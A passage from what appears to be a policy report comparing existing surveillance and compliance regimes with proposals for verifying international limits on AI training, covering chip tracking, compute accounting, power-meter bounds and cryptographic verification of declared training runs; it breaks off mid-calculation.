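American courts have done little to restrain the system. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that customers have no constitutional privacy interest in records held by their bank, so investigators do not need a warrant to search the reports. The Cato Institute thinks they should need one. The collection of these reports was first justified by tax and drug cases, but FinCEN has also analysed them for signs of human smuggling, including payments sent along common migration routes. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that gave the general public access to registers of companies' real owners, but the authorities kept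 their access.

### Account data for foreign tax offices

Tax authorities take a different approach, which doesn't depend on suspicion. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, developed a standard with the G20 in 2014 for sharing bank account data. Banks report all accounts held by foreign residents, with some exceptions, and governments exchange the data once a year. The OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi* puts the volume for 2024 at 171 million accounts holding almost €13 trillion, or about €76,000 each on average. These reports don't accuse anyone, so they can't be false alarms, but nearly all the data concern lawful accounts.

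OECD's *Peer Review of the Automatic Exchange of Financial Account Information 2025 Update* (2025) claims a "dramatic impact" on taxpayers and cites more than €135 billion in tax, interest and penalties. That sum overstates what automatic exchange has raised. According to OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025*, it covers all tax transparency standards since 2009, and the first automatic exchanges took place only in 2017. The total for 2024 alone was €4 billion, about €23 for each account reported.

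Recovered tax understates the effect if people have stopped hiding money. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) found that foreigners' deposits in tax havens fell by 11.5% after the exchange began. Some of the money apparently moved to the United States, which receives data from other countries under its own law but has not joined the standard. The EU Tax Observatory estimated in 2023 that offshore tax evasion had fallen by a factor of about three in a decade, although that estimate relies on more assumptions. These findings are probably the strongest evidence that monitoring private records can improve compliance with an international rule, and they also show that a large non-member can weaken such a rule.

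Data that countries exchange can be stolen from any tax office that receives them. In 2019 a hacker stole records on about five million people from Bulgaria's revenue agency, including some that other countries had sent, and several governments suspended their exchanges with it. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that when one tax authority requests data from another, a bank ordered to hand over a customer's information must be able to challenge the order. The customer has no such right against the order itself and may have to wait for a later tax dispute.

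### Athletes who report where they sleep

Many banned drugs leave the body within hours or days, so testers have to arrive unannounced and know where to go. The World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) therefore requires several thousand top athletes to file their plans every quarter, including where they will spend each night and one hour each day when a tester can find them. Three failures in twelve months, such as a missed test or a wrong address, usually mean a ban of up to two years, even if the athlete has taken no banned drug. WADA is a private foundation, as *An exemplary illustration of the distinction between private life and data protection* points out, so France had to write the requirement into its own law.

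French players' unions and athletes, including the cyclist Jeannie Longo, challenged that law at the European Court of Human Rights. In *FNASS v. France* (2018), the judges agreed that it intruded on private and family life, even in the athletes' own homes, but found unanimously that it did not violate their rights. According to the court's *Information Note 214* (2018), the judges reasoned that the rule protected health and fair competition. Registration lasted one year at a time, and athletes chose the place and hour of testing and could challenge both their selection and any penalty in court. The applicants had also not shown that testing only at training grounds would work, given how quickly drugs disappear from the body.

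The judges were less convincing on whether the system catches anyone, because on their reasoning no result could count against the rule. The athletes argued that the system did not catch anyone, since few tests came back positive. The court replied that deterrence could partly explain the low number, and that if doping was as common as the athletes alleged, this only strengthened the case for fighting it.

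Independent evidence suggests that deterrence was weak. Ulrich and colleagues surveyed athletes at the 2011 athletics world championships using a method that randomly assigns each person a question about either doping or a birthday, so that no individual answer is incriminating. They estimated that 44% had doped in the past year, but only 2 of 440 drug tests at the event were positive. A later reanalysis that allowed for careless answers produced a lower estimate. Testing has improved since 2011, but the gap between estimated doping and positive tests is too wide for a small correction to close.

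The system has burdened athletes in other ways. In a survey of 645 Danish elite athletes, Overbye and Wagner (2014) found that about three-quarters of those who had to report their whereabouts thought it took too much time, and four in ten said it had reduced their enjoyment of the sport. In 2016 hackers whom WADA linked to Russia broke into the database that holds athletes' filings and published some of their medical records.

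### Boats that report every minute

Some position trackers are used to enforce treaties. For example, the commission that manages tuna in the western and central Pacific requires them on boats that fish the high seas there. But the best-known court cases about trackers concern domestic American rules, and the courts reached opposite results.

In 2020 a US federal agency ordered charter boats that take small groups fishing or sightseeing in the Gulf of Mexico to install trackers that reported their position at least once an hour. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce* (2023). The equipment cost $3,000 plus $40 to $75 a month, or 13–15% of a typical owner's $26,000 net income in the first year. The boats accounted for an estimated 0.2% of fishing in the Gulf. Captains already had to report their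 trips and catches, and the government's lawyer could not name one who had lied. A tracker could not have exposed a false catch report anyway, because it only shows where the boat is.

The judges based the decision on the fisheries statute and on the agency's failure to weigh costs and answer privacy complaints. They wrote that the order "very likely" violated the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, but expressly left that question open. The whole reporting programme in the Gulf then lapsed, according to NOAA Fisheries. By insisting on constant tracking, the agency also lost the logbooks, which were less intrusive.

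Maine's lobster boats have to report their position every minute, even on personal trips. Atlantic states jointly adopted the plan behind this rule, mainly to keep rare whales from getting tangled in fishing lines. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the rule in *Thompson v. Wilson* in November 2025, and *Court sides with government regulators over tracking commercial lobster boats* (Noyes, 2025) quotes the judges calling the searches "minimally intrusive". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 5 October 2026, which leaves about 1,200 fishermen under the rule, as ABC News' *Supreme Court declines to hear case of a lobster fisherman* (2026) reports. Declining to hear a case does not mean the Court endorses the ruling.

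The difference lay mostly in whether the law treated the industry as "closely regulated", meaning that owners have long expected government oversight. Inspectors normally need a warrant to search commercial premises. In a closely regulated industry, they can search without one if the search serves a substantial public interest, the rules would not work without warrantless searches, and the rules are regular enough to stand in for a warrant. The lobstermen had conceded early on that their industry was closely regulated, and the First Circuit would not let them withdraw that concession. The Fifth Circuit decided that charter fishing was not closely regulated.

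That leaves room for argument about other businesses. The Supreme Court has recognised only four closely regulated industries (liquor, guns, mining and junkyards) and none since 1987. Lower courts have added dozens more, including farms and pharmacies, according to the fisherman's lawyers in *Thompson Reply* (2026). Cato Institute's *Thompson v. Wilson* warns that agencies could now impose constant tracking on all of them. AI developers have no comparable history of oversight, so an American agency that wanted a permanent feed of their job logs would probably need warrants or the companies' consent, at least at first. Years of licensing and inspection could create that history and make warrants unnecessary.

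There is surprisingly little evidence that trackers improve compliance, given how widely they are used. They help patrols find boats inside closed areas, but in the Gulf case the government had no record of false reports for them to reduce.

### Chemical plants and a poisoned doorknob

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, firms that handle more than set quantities of certain chemicals report them every year, and international inspectors visit about 240 industrial sites in a normal year. The inspectors mostly find paperwork mistakes. It is hard to say how much the visits deter anyone, because the worst known violations since the treaty took effect came from governments. Syria, for example, used chlorine, which is not on the treaty's lists because so many industries need it.

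When an American firm insists on a search warrant, the government can get an administrative one for a routine inspection by explaining how the site was selected, without having to suspect the firm of anything. For a challenge inspection, it needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause. A judge might have to refuse that warrant if the accusing country kept its intelligence secret, and the United States would then be in breach of the treaty. This conflict is only theoretical so far, but an agreement on AI would face it too, since much of the evidence for a hidden training run would probably come from spies.

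The treaty also requires members to make it a crime for private persons to do what it prohibits. The American law covers any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm, unless the purpose is peaceful. In 2006 Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had got her friend pregnant. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob. The friend burned her thumb and rinsed it with water. Local police did little, so postal inspectors set up cameras, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. She was sentenced to six years in prison.

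In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine Supreme Court justices sided with Bond. Six held that the statute did not cover a purely local crime, because Congress had not clearly said that it should. They observed that, read literally, it would apply to a parent who thought about killing the children's goldfish with a few drops of vinegar. The other three thought the statute covered Bond's conduct and was therefore unconstitutional. The majority avoided deciding how far a treaty can expand federal power, so the ruling gives only modest protection, which Congress could remove by writing a clearer law.

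Her case shows what can happen when drafters use broad wording to keep cheats from finding loopholes, though no treaty inspector helped catch her. A law against "assisting" a forbidden training run could likewise apply to a student who answered a question on a programming forum.

### People who stay on the safe side

People may also cut back on lawful activity simply because they know someone is watching, which researchers call a *chilling effect*. This effect is hard to measure because it consists of things people did not do.

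Several studies compare online behavior before and after June 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Penney (2016) tracked visits to 48 English Wikipedia articles on topics related to terrorism, such as "car bomb", over 32 months. Visits fell by about a fifth after the revelations and then kept declining, though they had been rising before. Articles on less sensitive subjects showed no similar break. Marthews and Tucker found that Google searches in several countries fell for terms that volunteers had rated as likely to get someone into trouble with the American government. Neither study can identify who stopped reading or searching, or rule out that terrorism was in the news less, but the agreement between two sources of data makes a coincidence less likely.

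Experiments can isolate the effect of surveillance but tend to be artificial. Stoycheff (2016) showed 255 people a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes, after reminding a randomly chosen group of them that the government might be monitoring them. The reminder made some participants less willing to voice an opinion they thought most others rejected. Participants only reported what they would do, and a few minutes in an online survey are weak evidence of how people respond to living under surveillance for years.

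The best evidence on the long-term effects of surveillance comes from East Germany. Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties across internal district borders, because the secret police had recruited informers at different rates in different districts. Decades later, people on the more heavily monitored side trusted others less, voted less and earned less. The design is strong because the neighbouring counties were otherwise much alike. But the informers served a dictatorship that ruined people's careers and imprisoned them, so these results are closer to an upper limit on the effects of a treaty body's monitoring than a forecast of them.

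The closest parallel to monitoring AI researchers is the scrutiny of American scientists with ties to China. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health, which funds much of the country's medical research, began investigating grant holders for undisclosed foreign links. Jia and colleagues (2024) followed more than 113,000 scientists and found that, after the investigations began, those who had legally collaborated with scientists in China became less productive than those who had collaborated with scientists in other countries. Xie and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent and found that 45% of those who had held federal grants now avoided applying for them, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to respond.

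The pandemic disrupted work with China in the same years, which may explain part of the lost productivity. Some of the investigated scientists also lost their jobs, so the study's results combine the effects of being watched and of fearing punishment. An engineer under an AI treaty would face both.

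## Monitoring AI chips, data centres and researchers

Most proposals limit the computation used to train AI models. Limiting dangerous abilities directly, such as helping someone make a pathogen, would be ideal, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and by the time testers have measured them, the developer already has the model. Computation is easier to limit because a developer can estimate it in advance, inspectors can compare it with the number of chips and the hours they ran, and the largest training runs need thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

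Some laws already contain compute thresholds, which trigger duties for developers but don't ban anything. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares them. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order required developers to report models above 10²⁶ FLOP, but the government has since revoked it.

The fullest proposal for a ban is a draft treaty by MIRI researchers, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025). It is meant to stop anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, because the researchers think such AI could cause human extinction. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and a technical body would run it day to day.

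| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shows its code and data in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's threshold and a thousandth of the cap in the Arden example. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed it by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, and because better training methods keep producing more capable models with the same amount of computation. The technical body could allow larger training runs for uses such as medical software and self-driving cars.

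### From the chip factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the finest circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts fewer than 20 essential factories. China is building its own supply chain, but a treaty body could probably still monitor production with a small staff. It would mostly watch the employees of a few large firms.

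Under the draft, inspectors would follow every AI chip from fabrication to installation in a declared data centre. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other, and the technical body would track each sale. Sales to non-members would normally be refused.

No such tracking exists today. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to dozens of countries, but some chips still reach them. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites the case of three men whom Singapore charged with fraud in February 2025 for allegedly misleading Dell and Supermicro about the destination of servers containing restricted Nvidia chips.

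Chips already in use are harder to trace. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure nobody removes any. MIRI thinks inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in.

The alternative is for each chip to report its own location. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres from the server. Using several servers can narrow the chip's location to a region. This is one of the better methods for privacy because it can show that a chip is in the right country without revealing the building or what the chip is doing. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and today's chips can't protect that key against a determined government.

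The United States has come close to requiring something like this, but had no such law as of mid-November 2026. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop the smuggling of advanced chips to China. A House committee passed a version in March 2026 that would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism for exported chips that shows whether anyone has diverted them (quoted in Rehman, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, 2026). The mechanism could be a location signal, an on-site audit or, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a statement from the company.

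The bill's supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Negotiators were expected to release the final text in December.

The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location signals would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. Foster's account is still believable, because since December 2025 the company has offered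 customers a tool for monitoring their own chips across several data centres.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points out that the bill calls its audits "periodic", and an owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them. Random schedules solve this problem in inspection games. Foster also plans a stricter bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, checked before the chip could connect. That would turn a system for finding smuggled chips into one for controlling who may use advanced chips.

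### Data centres and the work inside them

Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 AI chips and can probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. A site with 5,000 chips uses about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes. About 500 data centres worldwide use more than 10 megawatts, and over 80% of the industry's electricity goes to work other than AI, so a search based on power would mostly find data centres used by banks, shops and government offices. This is the main reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of buildings. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so smaller sites matter more.

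Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are used for by *compute accounting*. The operator logs every job, and inspectors rerun a sample on a computer that both sides trust, then add up the chip time to see how much remains unexplained. In a 30-day month, the Arden data centre has 3 million chip-days. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost four times that, so inspectors could detect one even with fairly sloppy accounts. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 11,600 chip-days, or 0.4% of the month, so to rule one out, inspectors would need to account for 99.6% of everything the chips did. A low threshold therefore requires much closer inspection of permitted work, including work for customers who have nothing to do with AI research.

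Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. Any one layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, and with all six in place, the others would compensate if one failed.

| Layer | What it would show | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | A log of what each chip did | Some features are common, but none is proven against a hostile state |
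| Taps on the cables between chips | Whether the data traffic fits the declared jobs | Proposed; engineers could add some versions to existing chips |
| Sensors outside the chips, such as power meters | Whether the declared jobs add up to the total computation | Meters exist; the full system is only proposed |
| Whistleblower programmes | What staff know about violations | Ready to use, but they depend on how many people know and how loyal they are |
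| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between people's accounts | Ready to use, but they depend on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Whatever spies can find | In use, but outsiders can't easily check the findings |

The hardware and cryptographic tools for this monitoring are not ready yet. One proposed device, a secure processor attached to an AI chip, might take less than two years to design and test. Scher and colleagues expect fully secure mechanisms inside chips to take two to five years, and in 2025 they knew of no significant progress. Until then, their draft relies on permanent inspectors and cameras, and requires chips that inspectors can't verify to be switched off. Cryptographic proofs might eventually let a firm show that it complied without revealing its data.

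A simpler option is to limit the connections between chips. Training a large model requires chips to exchange far more data than answering users' questions does. If small groups of chips were linked only by slow cables, they could still run a chatbot, but a large training run would be impractical. Inspectors would have to check the cables but would not need to see the code or the customers' data. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes this option as especially promising, although future training methods may need less communication between chips.

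### What a power meter can show

A power meter also sounds unintrusive. Every operation uses energy, so a meter that the operator can't tamper with gives an estimate of how much computation took place, though a rough one because different kinds of work use different amounts of energy per operation. If a machine used 100 units of energy and each operation takes between 0.8 and 1.25 units, it performed between 80 and 125 operations.

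Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden computation a power meter could fail to rule out on Nvidia A100 chips. They expressed this as a fraction of what the machine could do if it spent the whole period on the declared type of work. In the worst case the fraction was 1.16, more than the machine's entire declared capacity. A real cheater might not reach this upper limit, but a schedule designed to hide computation still hid at least 0.41. The upper limit fell to 0.059 when the verifier had much more access, including the ability to rerun declared work under known conditions.

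For the Arden data centre, which can perform 10²⁰ operations a second, these results give the time after which a forbidden run could no longer be ruled out.

| What the verifier has | β | Run of 10²⁷ FLOP | Run of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meter alone, worst case | 1.16 | 100 days | 2.4 hours |
| Meter alone, adversarial schedule | 0.41 | 280 days | 7 hours |
| Meter plus the most access | 0.059 | 5.4 years | 2 days |

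With enough access, power measurements could help enforce a high cap on a large site, but on their own they would be almost useless for enforcing MIRI's ban. These results assume a perfect meter and that the declared work actually ran, which inspectors would have to check another way. The results may also differ for newer chips.

### Monitoring AI in use

A limit on training doesn't cover what people do with a finished model. Models can also give better answers by computing for longer on each question, so a model trained below a threshold may match one trained above it. None of the compute thresholds Ansari examined accounts for this.

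Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring or controlling AI in use and found that fifteen rely on technology that large companies already sell or run. But these work mainly when the company providing the model cooperates and its users have limited skills and resources. None was adequate against a government determined to misuse a model it runs itself. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, though a second rater who assessed seven of them gave the same rating on five and differed by one point on the other two.

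Monitoring how a model is used also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring its training. Training logs mostly reveal a firm's secrets, but usage records contain what individuals asked the model about their health, work or politics. Software that screened those questions for violations would resemble the banks' monitoring of payments and would raise a similarly large number of false alarms.

The MIRI draft mostly leaves existing models alone. Scher and colleagues reasoned that the models of August 2025 did not obviously seem capable of doing much to bring superintelligence closer. That reasoning looks weaker now, since by November 2026 the head of a leading AI company was proposing a waiting period before a new model could help build its successor. Enforcing the wait would require someone to monitor what the model was working on.

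### How many chips can stay unwatched

The number of people a compute threshold affects depends on how quickly training becomes more efficient. Suppose an AI chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. In a day it performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹, so a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days, or about 960 chips for a month. At 2025 prices of roughly $31,000 a chip, those chips cost about $30 million. Few people own that many, and a monitoring system could leave everyone else unmonitored.

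Both MIRI papers use a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold every year. At that rate, the number of chips needed to match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with a month of training falls quickly.

| Years from now | Efficiency doubles yearly | Efficiency triples yearly | Efficiency grows fivefold yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 960 | 960 | 960 |
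| 1 | 480 | 320 | 190 |
| 3 | 120 | 36 | 8 |
| 5 | 30 | 4 | Less than 1 |

After five years of threefold annual gains, four chips are enough. They would cost about $125,000 at 2025 prices, or around $34,000 if hardware also keeps getting cheaper by a factor of about 1.3 a year, as it has recently. To prevent this, an inspectorate would have to track equipment that a small business or a keen hobbyist could afford.

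The threefold rate is an average from past data, and it could easily be wrong for the next five years. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of average progress. AI that does AI research could also speed up progress, but progress might slow if the easiest improvements have already been made.

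The draft lets people keep up to 16 high-end chips outside the monitored sites. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, assuming a faster number format than the one above. With the slower chips in this example, it would take about five years. But if efficiency triples yearly, in less than four years the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ FLOP model with one month of training. The limit would then have to come down, and Scher and colleagues already mention a possible limit of eight chips.

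The calculation matters less if the agreement is only meant to control the most capable models at any given time. Those will probably still need enormous data centres, because developers with more chips benefit from the new methods too. But Scher and colleagues believe that a fixed level of ability is dangerous no matter who else has it, and in that case the calculation matters a great deal. Regulators could monitor ever smaller computers, but Scher and colleagues doubt this would work and consider it morally undesirable. Their draft agreement is instead meant to stop efficiency from improving, which requires restricting research.

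### What the draft asks of chip owners and researchers

The draft treaty would not apply to a person with a gaming computer, but it would cover a university department with three eight-chip servers in one building, because 24 chips is over the limit. Within 120 days, the department's government would have to place the chips in a declared facility and register their type, number and, where possible, serial numbers. The department might have to send its servers to a larger data centre and use them over the internet. It would still own them, but would need to give 14 days' notice and get approval to move them. A broken chip would count as working until officials certified its destruction.

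Scher and colleagues don't consider remote access an excessive burden, since many researchers already rent computers this way. They are right about convenience, but the department's work would also be monitored continuously, even if it had nothing to do with advanced AI. Small owners have little protection against a stricter rule, because the head of the technical body could lower the 16-chip limit immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it.

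The restrictions on researchers go further and cover research into better ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for training outside monitored sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify this research as either controlled, meaning it could continue under monitoring, or banned. Governments would have to prevent banned research and could not support it through funding, teaching or publishing, so the resulting national laws could well apply to lecturers and journal editors. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease, would remain legal.

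To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, as well as people in "adjacent areas" who have never done any. A researcher's own government could sit in on the interview. The technical body could track where these people work and place auditors inside organisations that seem especially risky. The draft lists these measures as options, so negotiators could leave some out.

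The number of people affected depends mostly on what counts as adjacent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. About 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and the main chip companies employ around a million. If each interview took an official one working day, interviewing 5,000 people a year would take about 23 officials, and 70,000 about 320. A treaty body could afford either. Harm to science is a more serious concern, because American scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive after investigations began. Nobody knows how well the interviews would work. Better lie detectors might help, but Baker and colleagues warn that they would be easy to abuse.

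Governments have restricted knowledge before. Since 1946, American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, even a private citizen, thinks of it, although the courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. After the Cold War, an international centre paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. Scher and colleagues would consider both approaches. They also suggest in a footnote that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

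The draft would give whistleblowers unusually strong protection. It voids any contract that forbids them to report a violation, bans retaliation against them and their families, and offers them asylum. It doesn't promise them money, partly because governments might see that as paying their citizens to betray them. The technical body must keep a whistleblower's identity secret, but it must also pass everything it learns to the United States and China without filtering. An engineer who reported a secret American or Chinese project would therefore depend on an exception that the draft doesn't spell out. The requirement to share everything also conflicts with Daley's advice that a system should separate the answer about compliance from everything else it collects.

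Scher and colleagues accept that an authoritarian government could misuse these powers, but think the race to superintelligence carries a greater risk of tyranny.

### The objection that AI limits cannot be verified

Dodge and Hochberg reject the whole approach. They argue that arms control works by counting weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology. The same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change in what an inspector could count. They conclude that chip time, models and engineering talent can't be inspected or capped. They also expect China to cheat while American courts hold American companies to the treaty. They say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing their main passage on verification.

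The example of the brief and the phishing campaign concerns the use of a model, where the objection is strong. Ansari's finding that no method is adequate against a determined state also supports the objection. But the example has little bearing on a limit on training, which requires a large number of chips running for a long time. Baker and colleagues describe how inspectors could account for that time, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. Most of those answers haven't been tested against a state that wants to cheat, so they justify building and testing the tools but don't prove that the tools work. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that inspectors with more physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready.

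Dodge and Hochberg's alternative also relies on monitoring. They want the United States and its allies to deny advanced chips to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, including chips rented through the cloud. Enforcing this would require knowing where the chips are and who is using them, without help from those four countries. If that is feasible, tracking chips under a treaty should be easier.

Their political objection, that a great power can cheat and then obstruct the investigation, is harder to answer. It applies almost unchanged to the draft, which requires both the United States and China to approve a challenge inspection. Either could therefore block one on its own territory, though a refusal would look suspicious and each country would still have its spies.

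### Pacing AI without a ban

Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it, and they would require different monitoring. In July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Pacing automated research would require knowing how much of a company's research AI is doing and how fast the results are improving. The evidence for that is in the company's internal job logs and the daily work of its staff, not in chip counts or export records.

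In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. To enforce the wait, the evaluators would have to know when the new model was ready and see how the company used it afterwards. The plan would affect far fewer people than MIRI's draft, because it applies only to the leading developers, but it would expose more of their employees' everyday work.

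Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in November 2026. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. They suggested measuring ability by how well a model predicts text. This would require the least surveillance of people, since a monitor could test the model instead of watching the researchers. But the monitor would also have to confirm that the company had no stronger model than the one it submitted, which again means checking the chips and job logs. In December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure is easy to game and misses much of what makes models capable.

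## Proving compliance without handing over the data

To enforce a cap on training, inspectors need to know whether the Arden company kept to it. The files that would show this also contain its training method, its finished model and its customers' conversations, which inspectors don't need. *Privacy-preserving verification* lets inspectors check compliance while revealing almost nothing else in the files. If it worked perfectly, it would remove the transparency-security trade-off, because a government could prove its compliance without helping an enemy choose targets.

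Daley's filterability requirement makes this aim something engineers can test. The treaty's technical body would state what each method can reveal beyond the verdict, measure how much more it leaks when someone repeats questions or combines the answers with other data, and limit how long anyone keeps the data. Daley mentions research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, which falls well short of testing a whole monitoring system.

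| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What both sides have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information barrier | A radiation reading from a warhead | A green or red light | The electronics in the box |
| Zero-knowledge warhead test | Neutrons that pass through a warhead | The same count everywhere, if the warhead is real | The real warhead used for comparison |
| Commitment | Any file | A short code that fixes the file's contents | The mathematics behind the code |
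| Re-running samples | A few logged records | Match or mismatch | The room and computers used for the re-run |
| Secure hardware | Private data and agreed software | A result with a signature | The chip's maker, and the chip's resistance to tampering |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Private data and a public calculation | A proof that the result is right | The mathematics, and that the data are the real data |
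| AI inspector | Private files and a question | One of a few fixed answers | The model's judgement and the hardware it runs on |

### Testing a warhead without seeing inside it

Disarmament researchers worked on this problem long before AI developers did. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that American agreements with Moscow concentrated on dismantling missiles and bombers, not warheads. To verify that a country is scrapping warheads, inspectors have to confirm that the objects being scrapped are real warheads. The radiation that would show this also reveals the design, and a government may lose confidence in its deterrent if its enemies can model its weapons.

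An *information barrier* puts a computer between the measurement and the inspector. A detector reads the warhead's radiation, the computer compares the reading with what a warhead should produce, and the inspector sees only a light that shows whether they match. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) describes two such systems, CIVET and TRIS. Neither side can easily trust a device built by the other, because the host could make the light always show a match and the inspectors could make the device secretly record the reading. Opening the device may not reveal tampering. Researchers have sabotaged a chip just by changing its chemical make-up during manufacture, which is nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, three decades of work have produced no electronics that both sides can trust, apart from extremely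 simple chips.

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposes keeping electronics out of the sensitive step by firing neutrons through the warhead at an array of detectors that count them by forming tiny bubbles. Suppose a real warhead would let through enough neutrons to make 300 bubbles in one detector and 450 in another. The host secretly preloads those detectors with 700 and 550 bubbles, so both end at about 1,000. The inspectors see the same number everywhere and learn nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets through enough neutrons to make 500 bubbles in the first detector, that detector ends at about 1,200.

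The host could cheat by preloading the detectors to suit a fake. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two sets, and the inspectors choose at random which goes behind the suspect object and which behind a warhead they already accept as real. A host that rigged one set has an even chance of being caught each time, and a 97% chance over five rounds. The inspectors still need one warhead they are sure of, perhaps one they picked themselves from a deployed missile. The 2014 paper relied on simulations. Philippe and colleagues made the method work in a laboratory with metal cubes in 2016, but no treaty has used it yet.

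### Checking a declared training run

Software can check a training run with a procedure similar to the neutron test. Suppose a company called Arden declares a run of 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is under the cap of 10²⁷ and takes its 100,000 chips about 69 days. Every 100 seconds, the company saves a record of the model before that stretch of training, the data and settings used, and the model afterwards. This produces 60,000 records, each covering 10²² FLOP.

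1. **Commit.** The company computes a *hash* of each record, a code of 64 characters that works like a fingerprint, and sends it to the inspectors straight away. Changing one digit of the record would produce a completely different hash, and nobody knows how to find a second record with the same one. The company therefore can't rewrite its log later.
2. **Challenge.** Once they hold the hashes, the inspectors pick 300 records at random.
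3. **Open.** The company loads those records onto computers in a sealed room. The computers hash them again and compare the results with the hashes the inspectors hold.
4. **Re-run.** Starting from the "before" model, the computers repeat the training and check that they arrive at the "after" model.
5. **Apply the rule.** An agreed program adds up the computation and compares the total with the cap.
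6. **Report.** The inspectors receive either a pass or the hashes of the records that failed, and both sides watch the computers being wiped.

A hash doesn't hide something that is easy to guess. If a record contained only "yes" or "no", the inspectors could hash both words and see which one matched. The company prevents this by adding a long random number to each record before hashing it.

If a share p of the records is false and the inspectors check n of them, Cankaya gives the chance of finding at least one false record as

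1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For the Arden run, this gives the following chances.

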